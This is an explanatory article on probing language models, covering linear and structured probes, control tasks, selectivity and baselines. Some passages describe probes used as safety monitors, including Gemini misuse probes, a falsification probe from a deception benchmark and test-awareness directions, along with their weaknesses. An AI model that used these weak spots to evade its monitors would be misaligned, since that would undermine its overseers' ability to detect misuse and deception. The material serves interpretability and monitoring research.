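# Sparse and structured probing of language models

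## What does a single-label linear probe show, and what does it leave out?

A probe is a small supervised model that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. The property might be the tense of a verb, the language of a document or the harmfulness of a request. Researchers train the probe on labeled examples and leave the language model unchanged. If the probe then does well on new examples, the property is decodable, meaning that a probe of that kind can predict it from those numbers. Researchers have used probes for about a decade to study what neural networks represent, and Google DeepMind now also uses them to monitor a deployed system.

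The standard probe is linear and predicts a single label from a language model's internal activations. What it can show depends on how the model produces those activations.

### How a transformer produces activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an initial vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts, attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. In models that generate text, attention draws only on the current token and earlier ones (see the equations in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible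 next token.

Both parts add to the vector they receive instead of overwriting it. Later papers usually credit this picture to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*: each token has a running total, the residual stream, and every component takes its input from that total and adds its output back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, writes the total after layer ℓ, leaving out some normalisation steps, as in effect

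h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the initial vector. Something that layer 3 adds can therefore still be present at layer 30. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer.

Each neuron in the MLP has two vectors, k and v. The neuron takes the dot product of the incoming vector x with k, which is large when x matches the pattern in k. It then applies a nonlinear function σ and adds v, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. The MLP's output is the sum over all neurons, Σ σ(x·k_i) v_i, as in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026). The values σ(x·k_i), one per neuron, form a second kind of activation vector that a probe can use.

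The choice between the two matters for interpretation. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that a single neuron is more likely to mean something on its own because σ acts on each neuron separately. In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no such special status, but in practice they have some. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally attribute this to a quirk of Adam, a common training algorithm.

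*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses the example sentence "the actor will see the chef". At the token "actor", a text-generating model has not yet processed "chef", so the activation there carries no information about whether a chef will appear later. The activation at the closing full stop can carry information about the whole sentence, and Zhang and McCoy placed their probes of language models there.

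### The probe and its scores

For an activation h and D possible labels, a linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b). The matrix W has one row of weights for each label, and b adds one constant per label, so Wh + b is a list of D scores. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With only two labels, yes and no, the probe reduces to one direction w in activation space, and it predicts yes when w·h + b is above a threshold.

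Researchers train the probe by running the frozen language model over labelled texts, storing the activations, and adjusting W and b to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. They then score the probe on examples not used in training, and often train and score a separate probe for each layer.

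The meaning of a probe's score depends on the choice of examples. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, the probe may only separate people from everything else. If they are all names of other people, the probe may respond to politics in general, in which case it would also respond to "the Democratic Party".

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the simplest score, but it misleads when the label is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test sentences mention a chef, and a probe flags 30 sentences, 15 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 98%, the same as that of a probe that always answers no. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are right, here 15 of 30, or 0.5. Recall is the share of true cases that the probe flags, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives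 0.6.

AUC (also called AUROC) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A probe with a high AUC can still miss many positives when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, includes a linear probe for falsification with an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of positive cases. At a 1% rate, it caught only 18.9%.

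### From image classifiers to misuse monitors

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method under this name for image models. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the input misclassified 99% of validation images, and the error rate fell almost steadily with depth to 31%.

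Alain and Bengio explain that result by saying that the network rearranges information until a linear classifier can use it, since no layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked. A photograph of a lion and a printout of the file's bytes may contain the same facts, but a person can recognize the lion only from the photograph. A linear probe measures how accessible a property is to a linear classifier at a given layer, so a low score is weak evidence that the property is missing.

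Work on language had started slightly earlier, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. By 2017 to 2019, probing was a standard way to test what a language network had learned about parts of speech, syntax or meaning. For instance, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten tasks on simple linguistic features of sentences and ran them on three types of sentence encoder, trained in eight ways.

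Current uses are more practical. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The model already computes the activations, so only the probe adds computation. The paper's linear baseline averages w·h over all tokens of the prompt. Existing designs like this one generalised poorly from short training prompts to long prompts, and new architectures fixed much of this problem. Using a language model to judge only the cases where the probe was uncertain gave a lower test loss than using the language model alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

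Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used linear probes to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would solve a problem. For one small mathematics model, the probe's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies and 0.61 for question length alone. Sending each question to a suitable model based on such predictions matched the best single model on a mathematics benchmark at up to 70% lower cost. Comparing probes with simple baselines is worthwhile because the baselines can do better. For a general-purpose model of similar size, question length had an AUC of 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68 under the same decoding method.

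### What one label at a time leaves out

"The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" describe different events. Two perfectly accurate yes/no probes, one for "actor present" and one for "chef present", would both output yes for both sentences, so their combined output cannot distinguish the two. More data or a better layer would not help, because both sentences have the same labels.

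The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network stores concepts as directions in its activations. In Zhang and McCoy's formulation, each concept has a vector c_i, and the activation is the sum of these vectors, h = Σ c_i. If the concepts are just actor, see and chef, a sentence in which the actor sees the chef has the same sum as one in which the chef sees the actor, because addition ignores order. Real language models have different activations for the two sentences, but the two presence probes are not trained to detect the difference.

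Researchers can get round this by writing the role into the label. Zhang and McCoy trained separate linear probes for the subject, the verb and the object, with 77 occupations as possible subjects and objects. On three models that turn a sentence into a single vector, these probes were 96.5% to 100% accurate, so roles can be linearly decodable. But the researchers supplied the structure by fixing the sentence pattern and choosing three slots. The probes also work independently, so the subject and object probes could both answer "actor" for our sentence. A sentence with a subordinate clause would need new slots and new probes. Binding, the link between a thing and its role, enters only through the labels. More broadly, Belinkov points out that a probe can only test for a property that someone has already thought of and annotated.

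A linear probe also reveals little about which neurons carry the information. An ordinary probe usually puts some weight on every neuron, and a neuron with a large weight is not necessarily a detector for the property. One reason is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network stores more concepts than that, some of them must interfere. Single neurons then respond to several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues found many such neurons in the early layers of the models they studied, and neurons that seemed dedicated to a single concept in the middle layers.

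A good score also doesn't prove that the model uses the property. The probe is trained on a finished model, and its success shows only a correlation between activations and labels. Testing whether the model uses the property requires an intervention, in which researchers change an activation to see whether the model's output changes. Zhang and McCoy gave a model a prompt that states that the actor will see the student, then stops where the model should name the one who sees. They replaced one activation with the corresponding activation from the same prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor", and measured how far the model's completion moved towards "linguist". The swap worked at the subject's token in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

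Other interventions have had mixed results. Belinkov reports one study in which adjusting activations along a probe's gradient improved a model's handling of subject-verb agreement, and another in which removing a highly decodable property did not necessarily harm the model's predictions much. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes could flag hallucinations (confident false statements) in advance, but attempts to correct them by altering activations failed in all seven models. This shows that being able to detect a property doesn't guarantee being able to control it. It is weaker evidence than it seems that the models don't use the property, because the attempts may have failed only because they altered the activations in the wrong way.

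### Two departures and a shared doubt

Researchers have moved away from the single-label linear probe in two ways. Some restrict the probe's input. A k-sparse probe, for example, can use at most k neurons, so a good score points to particular neurons. Others use structured probes, which predict something with related parts, such as a syntax tree, the state of a game board or a set of role assignments. A successful structured probe would give different outputs for the actor and chef sentences.

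Neither change settles whether a probe found the property in the activations or learned it from its training labels, a doubt that applies to all probes. Suppose a probe has to sort words into nouns and verbs. The activation at "chef" will almost certainly identify the word. If "chef" is labelled as a noun in the training data, the probe can memorise that pairing and answer correctly even if the language model has no representation of nouns. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) raises this worry about larger probes in particular, since they have more capacity to learn the task themselves. Structured probes often need more parameters because their outputs are richer, so the doubt is more serious for them than for sparse probes.

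A probe can also learn incidental patterns in its dataset. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for harmful requests scored 98.8% on test data from the same source as its training data, but 7.5% on HarmBench, a different dataset. The probe had not learned to detect harmfulness in general, which the first score did not show. A probe can even score well on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. Comparisons with random networks and simple text statistics catch some of these cases. To detect memorised words, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, which keep the inputs but assign the answers at random, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising.

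## How can a finding about the model be told apart from something the probe learned?

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a probe found a property in the activations or memorised its training labels. In most tests, researchers remove whatever the language model supposedly contributes, run the probe again and see how much its score drops.

### The control task, step by step

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a comparison that researchers still adapt. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent layers instead of a transformer's attention, for parts of speech. Their data, the Penn Treebank, gives each word in a large set of English sentences one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The control task keeps the sentences and the 45 tags but changes which words get which tags:

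1. For every distinct word in the corpus (a word type), draw a tag at random. Draw common tags more often, so that the random tags are about as frequent as the real ones.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that same tag, whatever the sentence. If "chef" draws "past-tense verb", it is a past-tense verb everywhere.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags, and score it on held-out sentences.
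4. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Step 2 is essential because it gives every occurrence of a word the same tag. If each occurrence got its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on new sentences. With fixed tags, a probe can succeed on new sentences, but only by identifying each word and applying the tag it memorized for that word in training. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

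Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with an MLP probe, which computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g replaces negative numbers with zero. The MLP's hidden layer had 1,000 units by default. These are their accuracies, in per cent, on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
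| Linear, 40% dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP, 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The two default probes, one linear and one an MLP, differ by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so the real scores alone don't show how much more the MLP can memorise. It learns the random tags almost as well as the real ones, though even the linear probe memorises a good deal.

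Selectivity doesn't measure how much of a probe's score comes from the language model. The default MLP could memorise tags, but it may not have done so when trained on the real ones, which follow rules that may be easier to learn than a list. High control accuracy removes a reason for confidence in the real score, but it doesn't show that the score is uninformative. Hewitt and Liang suggest thinking of probes as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than as thermometers, which was Alain and Bengio's comparison.

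The linear and MLP probes also made different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten of each and found that the MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But the MLPs often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one, an error the linear probes made much less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the MLP finds one sign that the word is a proper noun and another that it is plural, and combines them into a category that ELMo may not have assigned. If they are right, a flexible probe can misrepresent a model even when it uses real information from the activations.

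### Making a probe more selective

The most effective change to the MLP, shown in the last row of the table, was cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10. This lowered its score by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 points on the random ones. The smaller probe has to represent each word with ten numbers, which is enough to sort words roughly into parts of speech but makes it hard to keep thousands of unrelated entries apart.

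Training on fewer sentences also helped with tagging. Hewitt and Liang tried about a tenth and a hundredth of the full training set of 39,832 sentences. A probe can learn a general rule from a few examples, but it can memorise a word's random tag only if it sees that word in training. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also helped, but only at some strengths, which had to be found by trial and error.

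Dropout, which sets a random share of values to zero during training, was the usual way to limit overfitting in probes at the time. It did not make the MLP taggers more selective. Setting 40% of values to zero slightly raised the MLP's accuracy on both the real and the random tags. Stopping training early also had little effect on tagging. A researcher could therefore follow normal practice and still end up with a probe that memorises easily. High accuracy on held-out sentences doesn't rule this out, because most of their words also occur in training.

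### Why the better-scoring layer may not be the better one

Researchers often compare a probe's accuracy across layers to find where a model represents a property. ELMo has two layers that use context, and several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from the first. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, which reached 97.2% accuracy on layer 1 and 96.6% on layer 2. But the probe's selectivity was higher on layer 2, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on layer 1. From layer 1 to layer 2, the MLP probe's accuracy also fell, from 97.3% to 97.0%, while its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 8.8.

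A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, and layer 1 is closer to the input than later layers are. A probe on layer 1 may therefore score higher because it can identify the word more easily, not because the layer represents parts of speech better. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

Hewitt and Liang also tested a third set of activations, which they made by passing ELMo's trained word vectors through recurrent layers with random weights. A linear probe predicted parts of speech from these with 96.3% accuracy, only 0.3 points lower than from ELMo's second layer. An MLP probe did slightly better on the random version (97.1% against 97.0%). These accuracies alone give little evidence that the second layer had learned anything about parts of speech. But the linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the random version,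 so on the trained layer it reached about the same accuracy with much less access to word identity.

### A control for a structured output

The same idea extends to outputs with related parts, but choosing the random answers takes more care. Hewitt and Liang worked with dependency trees, in which each word points to another word, its head. In "the actor will see the chef", both "actor" and "chef" point to the verb "see". The probe predicts the position of each word's head.

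A fixed random position for each word type would not work, because position 17 doesn't exist in a six-word sentence. Hewitt and Liang instead gave each word type one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. Each rule works in a sentence of any length. With one possible draw, our sentence becomes:

| Word | Position | Real head | Rule drawn | Control answer |
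|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 2 (actor) | first word | 1 |
| actor | 2 | 4 (see) | itself | 2 |
| will | 3 | 4 (see) | last word | 6 |
| see | 4 | none (root) | not scored | not scored |
| the | 5 | 6 (chef) | first word | 1 |
| chef | 6 | 4 (see) | first word | 1 |

Both occurrences of "the" follow the same rule, as they must. The control answers do not form a tree, since "actor" points to itself. This was acceptable because Hewitt and Liang scored each word separately and did not require answers to the real task to form a tree either. A probe that can only output trees could not produce these control answers, so it would need a different control.

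The simplest probe for this task is bilinear. It gives word j the score h_j·(A h_i) as a possible head of word i, where A is a learned matrix, and softmax turns the scores for all the words in the sentence into probabilities. With default settings, it found 89.0% of real heads and 82.4% of control answers, a selectivity of 6.6. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7, which means that it learned the arbitrary rules better than the syntax. With two hidden layers, the MLP scored 93.9% and 92.0%, a selectivity of 1.9.

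In this case, 40% dropout did raise the bilinear probe's selectivity, from 6.6 to 16.7, and its accuracy, from 89.0% to 90.4%. The weight-decay setting that Hewitt and Liang chose for this probe gave a selectivity of only 7.9. Training on fewer sentences, which had worked for tagging, badly hurt accuracy on the real heads. The reversal between ELMo's layers was also less clear than for tags. Hewitt and Liang describe it as consistent across all probes, but for the bilinear probe they report a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

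Selectivity is useful for comparing probes or layers on one task with one control. The scores of 6.6 here and 26.0 for tagging come from different tasks and controls, so they do not show that ELMo represents syntax less well than parts of speech. A guess among three rules is right far more often than a guess among 45 tags, and a probe can find the first or last word of a sentence without any grammatical information.

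Always choosing the most selective probe can also miss information that the model encodes. The MLPs remained the most accurate probes for heads even after tuning, and Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about trees. Information-theoretic measures are another way to weigh such a gain in accuracy against the extra capacity that produced it.

### Objections to control tasks

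Hewitt and Liang wrote that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". If control accuracy depends only on the probe, it should stay about the same when the language model is untrained. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) by resetting all 117 million of GPT-2's parameters to random values. Control accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for an MLP probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear one, so it depends on the language model too.

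This corrects the description of control tasks more than it undermines their use. Hewitt and Liang themselves stressed that probe and representation act together, and their comparison of ELMo's layers relies on control accuracy changing while the probe's design stays the same. Control accuracy is best understood as measuring how easily a given probe can identify words from given activations. Two models may differ in selectivity because one keeps word identity in a more accessible form.

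Replacing trained weights with random ones doesn't always lower control accuracy. On the partly random version of ELMo, the linear probe's control accuracy was 75.7%, higher than on either trained layer. That version kept its trained word vectors, which make words easy to identify, while the untrained GPT-2 kept no trained weights. Baselines called "untrained" can therefore differ in how much training they retain.

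Li and colleagues proposed replacing the probe with a prompt. They repeated the target word after the sentence and trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens so that GPT-2 itself produced the tag as its next token. This method scored 94.3% on the real tags and 74.5% on random ones. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the MLP probe and 40.8 for the linear probe. On an untrained GPT-2, prompting scored 13.1% on the real tags, barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, while the MLP probe still reached 47.9%. Prompting therefore looks like the least trustworthy method when judged by the control task, but the most trustworthy when judged by the untrained network.

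Li and colleagues rely on the result from the untrained network to conclude that prompting learns little on its own. That conclusion is hard to accept in full, because in their control experiment the prefix learned arbitrary tags for three quarters of the words when used with a trained model. They acknowledge that the prefix may have failed on the untrained network only because it needs a functioning network to steer.

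Another objection is that some experiments do not need a control task. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, such as the number of p's in "apple", and tested them only on words that were not in the training data. They argue that a control for memorised words is unnecessary here because a probe cannot succeed by recalling words it has never seen.

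That is correct for whole words, and Datta and colleagues note that Hewitt and Liang accept such splits as a remedy. But the probe could still use other shortcuts. Long words tend to contain more of any letter, so a probe could do better than chance by estimating length. Different words can also share their last token, such as a common ending, and for words of several tokens the probe used the activation at the last one. Datta and colleagues separately tested individual tokens, with no token in both sets, which avoids the second problem but not the first. Comparing the probe with a classifier that saw only the word's length and last token would help check for both.

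Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that probes may learn from neighbouring words. The activation at "chef" carries information about the words around it, because the language model moves information between positions. If the activation shows that the previous word was "the", a probe can predict "noun" without any representation of nouns. A control task that assigns tags by word type does not measure how well a probe can use neighbouring words, since its answers depend only on the word itself. One could assign random tags by the previous word instead, or train a classifier directly on the word and its neighbours. If that classifier matched the probe, the probe's score would not be evidence that the model had represented parts of speech.

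### Shuffled labels

A simpler control, used in many recent papers, is to shuffle the labels across all examples and retrain the probe. This is a much weaker test than a control task. Shuffling removes any stable link between words and labels, so memorising words doesn't help on new examples, and even a very flexible probe should fall to chance. A score above chance would reveal a fault in the procedure, such as picking the best of many layers on the test data, but this control can't show whether the probe trained on real labels memorised words.

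Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used shuffled labels as a control in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They probed five models for factors that people consider when they assign blame, such as whether a person acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent harm. The probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance, while the real probes for intention and duty approached 90% in the larger models. The way they split the data was a stronger safeguard. For scenarios built from templates, they trained on seven types and tested on the eighth, so a probe could not rely on having seen the same kind of story before.

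Shuffling becomes more informative when it leaves a suspected shortcut intact. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used this kind of shuffle with activations from written reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks, then copied the activation at each reasoning token into a separate run in which the model had to answer immediately. An activation counted as "recovering" if copying it made that run give the correct answer. Linear probes predicted this label with a mean AUC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen.

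Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could exploit this by detecting only how far into the reasoning an activation occurs. To control for this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. This preserved each position's success rate but randomized which questions succeeded there. A probe can beat chance on this control only by using position.

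The control probes had a mean AUC of 0.552 for Llama and 0.532 for Qwen, so mean selectivity was 0.284 and 0.263. Selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task, but sometimes barely. For Qwen on a causal judgement task, the probe's AUC was 0.524 and its selectivity 0.042. Mehrafarin and Konstas also ran a control closer to Hewitt and Liang's, with one fixed random label for each position. This gave lower mean selectivity, 0.221 for Llama and 0.197 for Qwen, because a probe that can read position fairly well gains more from learning an arbitrary label for each position than from learning that position's success rate.

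These results make position an unlikely explanation for most of the score, but other explanations remain, such as question difficulty. Activations from easier questions may recover the answer more often at every position. Shuffling labels within a position breaks the link between a question and its labels, so a probe that detected easy questions would score above this control too. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all activations from one question on the same side of the training split. This prevents the probe from memorising particular questions, but it could still learn what easy questions have in common. Shuffling labels among questions of similar difficulty would test whether it does.

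### Random directions and random projections

Some probes are not trained in the usual sense. Researchers average the activations for each of two sets of prompts, use the difference between the averages as a direction, and check how well it separates a different set of examples. They don't fit the direction to that set's labels, so limiting the probe's capacity would make no difference.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines probe directions meant to show whether a model represents being tested. The usual score is the largest value of |AUC − 0.5| over all layers. Even a meaningless direction scores above zero, because the absolute value counts a below-chance result as an above-chance one, and the maximum selects whichever of the 24 to 36 layers deviates most from 0.5 by chance. The proper baseline is therefore the score of a meaningless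 direction, calculated in the same way.

Noël made such directions by changing one step. If a_i and b_i are the activations for the two prompts in pair i, the real direction is the average of a_i − b_i over n pairs. The control is

d = (1/n) Σ s_i (a_i − b_i)

where each s_i is +1 or −1 at random. The prompts, the averaging and the choice of layer stay the same, and only the meaning of the labels disappears. Over four models and two ways of formatting the prompts, these directions reached between 70% and 116% of scores that an earlier study had published. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the control averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

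One model beat the control by two standard deviations under the first format, two others did so under the second, and none did under both. Noël concludes only that this score often cannot show that a model represents being tested, not that the models lack such a representation. The result also depends on the type of random direction used as a control. Of the seven models Noël tested with his own directions, three scored below the control with flipped labels, but six scored below a control made of random vectors. A paper that reports only "better than random directions" therefore leaves out which type it used, which readers need to know to interpret the result.

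Noël also tested whether the wording of the prompts determined the result. The prompts paired six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and the task text was the same in all 36 combinations. Two directions built from the same wording but different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built from different wordings. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15, so a study that used only one could have found either trend. Four models are few for a correlation, but further runs on two other model families also produced both positive and negative correlations.

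A random-projection control tests the narrower question of whether a probe needs more than a small, arbitrary sample of the activation. It multiplies the activation by a random matrix, which leaves a smaller set of arbitrary mixtures of its coordinates. In Yu and colleagues' study, the probes generally beat a control with 64 such mixtures, which suggests that they did need more. This result doesn't rule out memorisation or superficial cues, because the projection can preserve those along with everything else.

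### Classifiers that see only the text

The most revealing control can be one that doesn't use the language model. Noël trained a classifier on word counts from the 400 texts that test-awareness studies use to score their directions. It separated artificial multiple-choice questions from real user requests with an AUC of 0.993, because words like "choice" and "write" were enough. Text length alone gave 0.595. Any direction that responds to the format of a prompt would do well on these texts, whether or not the model represents being tested.

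The text classifier's score is evidence that the test set is too easy to separate by superficial means. It doesn't show that the classifier is better than the direction. Noël says a direct comparison is unfair because the classifier was trained on labels from the same set of texts, while the direction came from other prompts.

The comparison is fairer when the probe trains on the same labels. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on TF-IDF features, which count words and give more weight to those that occur in few texts. Their probes beat this classifier at most layers in the three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They don't claim this for the two smaller models, so the evidence there is weaker. Beating the classifier also doesn't rule out every textual shortcut, because TF-IDF features ignore word order and would not distinguish the two actor and chef sentences.

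Both kinds of control are necessary when the property is a difference between two collections of text. Braun (2026) makes this case in *Excess Separability*, another single-author preprint, for probes that look for benchmark contamination, meaning test questions that a model saw in training. Such a probe learns to separate suspect questions from questions the model has not seen. If the unseen questions are newer, the probe can succeed by using topic or style. Braun therefore calls for both random labels and the strongest possible classifier built from the visible differences between the two sets.

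Braun then found a problem with subtracting any baseline. The baseline is an estimate, and it changes with how the data are split. In four tests on models that researchers had deliberately contaminated, the baseline varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the chance distribution he used to judge the corrected score. His one significant result went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745 once he accounted for this variation. Selectivity is also a difference between two estimates, and it changes slightly with each draw of random tags. A gap as large as Hewitt and Liang's 26.0 against 4.5 is unlikely to depend on the draw, but a gap of a point or two could. Repeating the control with several draws and reporting the spread would show whether it does.

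### Untrained networks

Running the same probe on a network with random weights tests whether training the network contributed anything to the result. Li and colleagues found that an MLP probe identified parts of speech with 94.0% accuracy on trained GPT-2 and 47.9% on an untrained version, so training clearly matters. But 47.9% is still far above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, because a network with random weights preserves some information about its input, which the probe can recover.

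Part of the gain from training came from words becoming easier to identify, rather than from knowledge of grammar. The same probe improved by 46 points on the real tags, but it also improved by 24 points on random tags, which have nothing to do with grammar. The linear probe gained 51 points on real tags and 13 on random ones, which is stronger evidence that training taught the model something about parts of speech. Seeing this difference requires testing both the trained and untrained networks on both real and random tags.

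*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) relied on such a baseline for a claim about when models learn. It studied the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. A model's readout is the matrix that turns its last activation into a score for each possible next token, and it is also learned during training. At 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B scored "is" above "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When the final model's readout was applied to the same activation, "are" scored higher. Linear probes on the activations of Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B could also identify whether the subject was singular or plural earlier in training than the models' own readouts gave the right verb.

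A probe that had learned the task itself would produce the same gap between probe and model. He et al. therefore ran the probe on the model at step 0, before any training. They also trained one probe on the prompt's tokens alone and another on random numbers unrelated to the prompt. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored below 0.56. In nearly all cases, they put prompts that shared a noun or a pair of names on the same side of the train-test split, so the probe could not benefit from having seen those words.

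The step-0 score matters most for tasks that depend on where words occur. One such task uses prompts like "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", where the correct continuation is "Jane". An untrained transformer already mixes information across positions, so its activations may reveal which name came first or occurred twice. Only a score higher than at step 0 would show that training helped.

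Two further results make the explanation more plausible. Applying the final readout to an early activation requires no new classifier, although that readout benefited from later training. He et al. also trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. With a higher learning rate, the models' answers caught up with the probes sooner, and the final loss changed little. They trained each model just once, so this is only supporting evidence.

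### Matching controls to explanations

The controls test different explanations of a high score, so a probe can pass one and fail another. The choice of control depends on which explanation is plausible for the data. None of the controls replaces an intervention as a test of whether the model uses the property.

| Rival explanation of a high score | Control that tests it |
|---|---|
| The probe identified the word and recalled its label | A fixed random label for each word type, or test words that never occur in training |
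| The probe estimated the position in the text | Real labels shuffled within each position |
| The probe used neighbouring words, topic, format or length | A classifier trained on those features of the text alone |
| The score reflects luck or the choice of the best layer | Shuffled labels, with every later step repeated |
| A meaningless direction would separate the examples as well | Random directions, or directions built from randomly flipped labels |
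| A small, arbitrary sample of the activation would be enough | A probe on a random projection |
| The property is decodable without any training | The same probe on an untrained network |
| The result depends on how the researcher worded the prompts | The same measurement with many wordings |

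## How much should a probe's complexity count against it?

Many researchers prefer simple probes because these probes memorise less and because their success shows that a property is easily accessible. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, instead recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex.

### Probing as a measurement of information

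Their argument starts from the purpose of probing. If the aim is to find out how much an activation R reveals about a label T, information theory already has a quantity for this, mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label for someone who knows only how often each label occurs. H(T | R) is the uncertainty left for an ideal predictor that also has the activation. In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, which has 16 part-of-speech tags, H(T) was 3.61 bits.

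The ideal predictor is unknown, but any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe's average cross-entropy on new examples cannot be lower than H(T | R), so the bound is H(T) minus that cross-entropy. A more accurate probability estimate gives a tighter bound, and restricting the probe can only make the bound looser. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) uses the same criterion to choose among probes that work on selected dimensions.

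Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, write the relationship as an equation:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term is the probe's own error, or how far its probabilities q are from the true probabilities p given the activation. This term is never negative, so even a perfect probe cannot bring the loss below H(T) − I(T; R). A low loss on new examples therefore requires both informative activations and a good probe. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that Hewitt and Liang were right to separate two causes of a good score, informative activations and a probe that has learned the task, but the equation doesn't make these alternatives.

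Mutual information doesn't resolve Hewitt and Liang's concern about memorised words, because it doesn't distinguish an activation that only identifies "chef" from one that represents it as a noun. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, but ask why memorisation should count against a probe when knowing a language includes memorising words.

### Activations contain no more than the text

The problem with this definition follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information. A language model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues add that the amounts are equal if no two sentences produce the same activations, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from its activations. The amounts are very likely equal for BERT, the transformer they studied,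 but they would also be equal for an untrained network that kept all sentences distinct. They therefore call the search for syntax in activations "nonsensical" under their own definition.

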